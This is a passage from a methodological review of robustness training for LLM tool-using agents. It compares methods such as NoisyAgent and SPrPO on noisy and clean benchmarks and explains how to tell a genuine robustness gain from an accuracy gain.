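The team tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on clean tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, and on the noisy versions in AgentNoiseBench. Averaged over the six domains, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's noisy score from 14.9% to 22.1%, and NoisyAgent raised it to 25.9%. So about two thirds of the improvement under noise came without noisy training. The 3.8 points that NoisyAgent added came with a gain of 1.3 points on clean tasks. For the larger model, NoisyAgent added 4.7 points under noise and 1.8 on clean tasks. In both cases the clean gain predicts about a third of the noisy gain or less.

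The team also trained versions of the smaller model with parts of the method removed, and tested them on food-delivery tasks:

| Training | Clean score | Noisy score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75 | 11.75 | 14.5% |
| No noise | 21.25 | 16.00 | 24.7% |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.75 | 13.25 | 10.2% |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 21.50 | 20.00 | 7.0% |
| Full method | 22.25 | 21.50 | 3.4% |

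The agents trained with fixed difficulty and without noise differ by a quarter of a point on clean tasks but by 4 points under noise. Clean accuracy can't explain the larger gap, though random variation between runs could. Relative drops can also mislead. The agent trained with noise in every attempt lost only 10% of its successes under noise, compared with 25% for the agent trained without noise, but it solved fewer tasks both with and without noise.

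NoisyAgent's training used much the same kinds of noise as the test, and several of its developers also built AgentNoiseBench. The training tasks were different, so the agents hadn't simply memorised the test, but the results don't show how they would handle unfamiliar kinds of fault. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a very similar training schedule for a large model, which also made big gains under noise and scored similarly or slightly better on standard benchmarks.

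Noisy training can also lower accuracy. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), agents trained with rare tool failures did about as well on clean tests as agents trained without them, but training with a 10% failure rate clearly lowered clean scores.

### What a convincing claim needs

Testers first need a comparison model that is equally accurate and differs only in the perturbed training. They can save copies of the ordinary model throughout training and pick the one whose clean score matches. They should also compare models trained for the same length of time, because image classifiers' effective robustness faded during fine-tuning, and a partly trained copy may differ in more than accuracy.

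The comparison model should get the same treatment without the part being tested. Sachin Gupta's *AgentFaultBench* (2026) does this for prompts instead of training. It injects tool errors into agents working in GitLab, a platform for managing code, and gives some agents advice on recovering from errors and others a neutral reminder. In the three main comparisons, the advice changed success by −8.3, 0.0 and +1.1 points. A revised version of the advice did better on six related tasks that Gupta hadn't used to write it, with 161 successes in 192 runs against 142 for neutral feedback. If the comparison agents had received no message, part of any gain could have come from the reminder to keep going.

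Testers also need disturbances that the training didn't include. Zhou and colleagues ran such a test with misleading labels. Training on only rewordings and decoys raised accuracy on misleading labels from 18.8% to 23.0%, even though that model's clean score was about 2 points lower. Adding misleading labels to a training set of the same size raised accuracy to 30.3%. So about a third of the gain came from training on other disturbances, and the rest required training on misleading labels.

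The choice of unseen fault matters too. In *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026), a small agent trains in a simulated back office where tools fail, return old data or cut lists short. The test adds two faults that never occur in training. In one, the tool carries out a change but reports a timeout, so an agent that has only learned to repeat failed calls risks refunding a customer twice. A higher score on such faults still can't be called a robustness gain without also comparing scores on runs without faults.

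Training is partly random, so each version needs several training runs. On WebShop, the clean scores of Wang and Li's three ordinary agents had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, more than the 3-point clean gain from SPrPO. Zhou and colleagues got their error bars by resampling test tasks, which doesn't account for variation between training runs.

Finally, a study should report the net gain and the change in effective robustness together. With the equal-odds assumption, the results above split as follows, in percentage points:

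| Method and test | Clean gain | Net gain under perturbation | Predicted from the clean gain | Change in effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPrPO, ALFWorld, Gaussian noise | +4.3 | +11.0 | +9.8 | +1.2 |
| SPrPO, ALFWorld, 5% dropout | +4.3 | +10.0 | +11.2 | −1.2 |
| SPrPO, WebShop, Gaussian noise | +3.0 | +11.4 | +2.0 | +9.4 |
| ToolRL-DR, all perturbations | +0.5 | +5.9 | +0.5 | +5.4 |
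| NoisyAgent, 8B model | +1.3 | +3.8 | +1.1 | +2.7 |
| NoisyAgent, 32B model | +1.8 | +4.7 | +1.5 | +3.2 |

The two ALFWorld rows depend heavily on the assumption because their clean gains are large. In the other rows, the clean gain is so small that the logit line would need a slope of about 3 or more to account for the whole net gain.

Even a method that does well on both measures may not be worth using. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed SPrPO's protection for sensitive channels, the WebShop agent scored 8.3 points higher than the ordinary agent under Gaussian noise but 8.2 points lower on clean tasks. It would be the better choice only if it faced that much noise at least about half the time.
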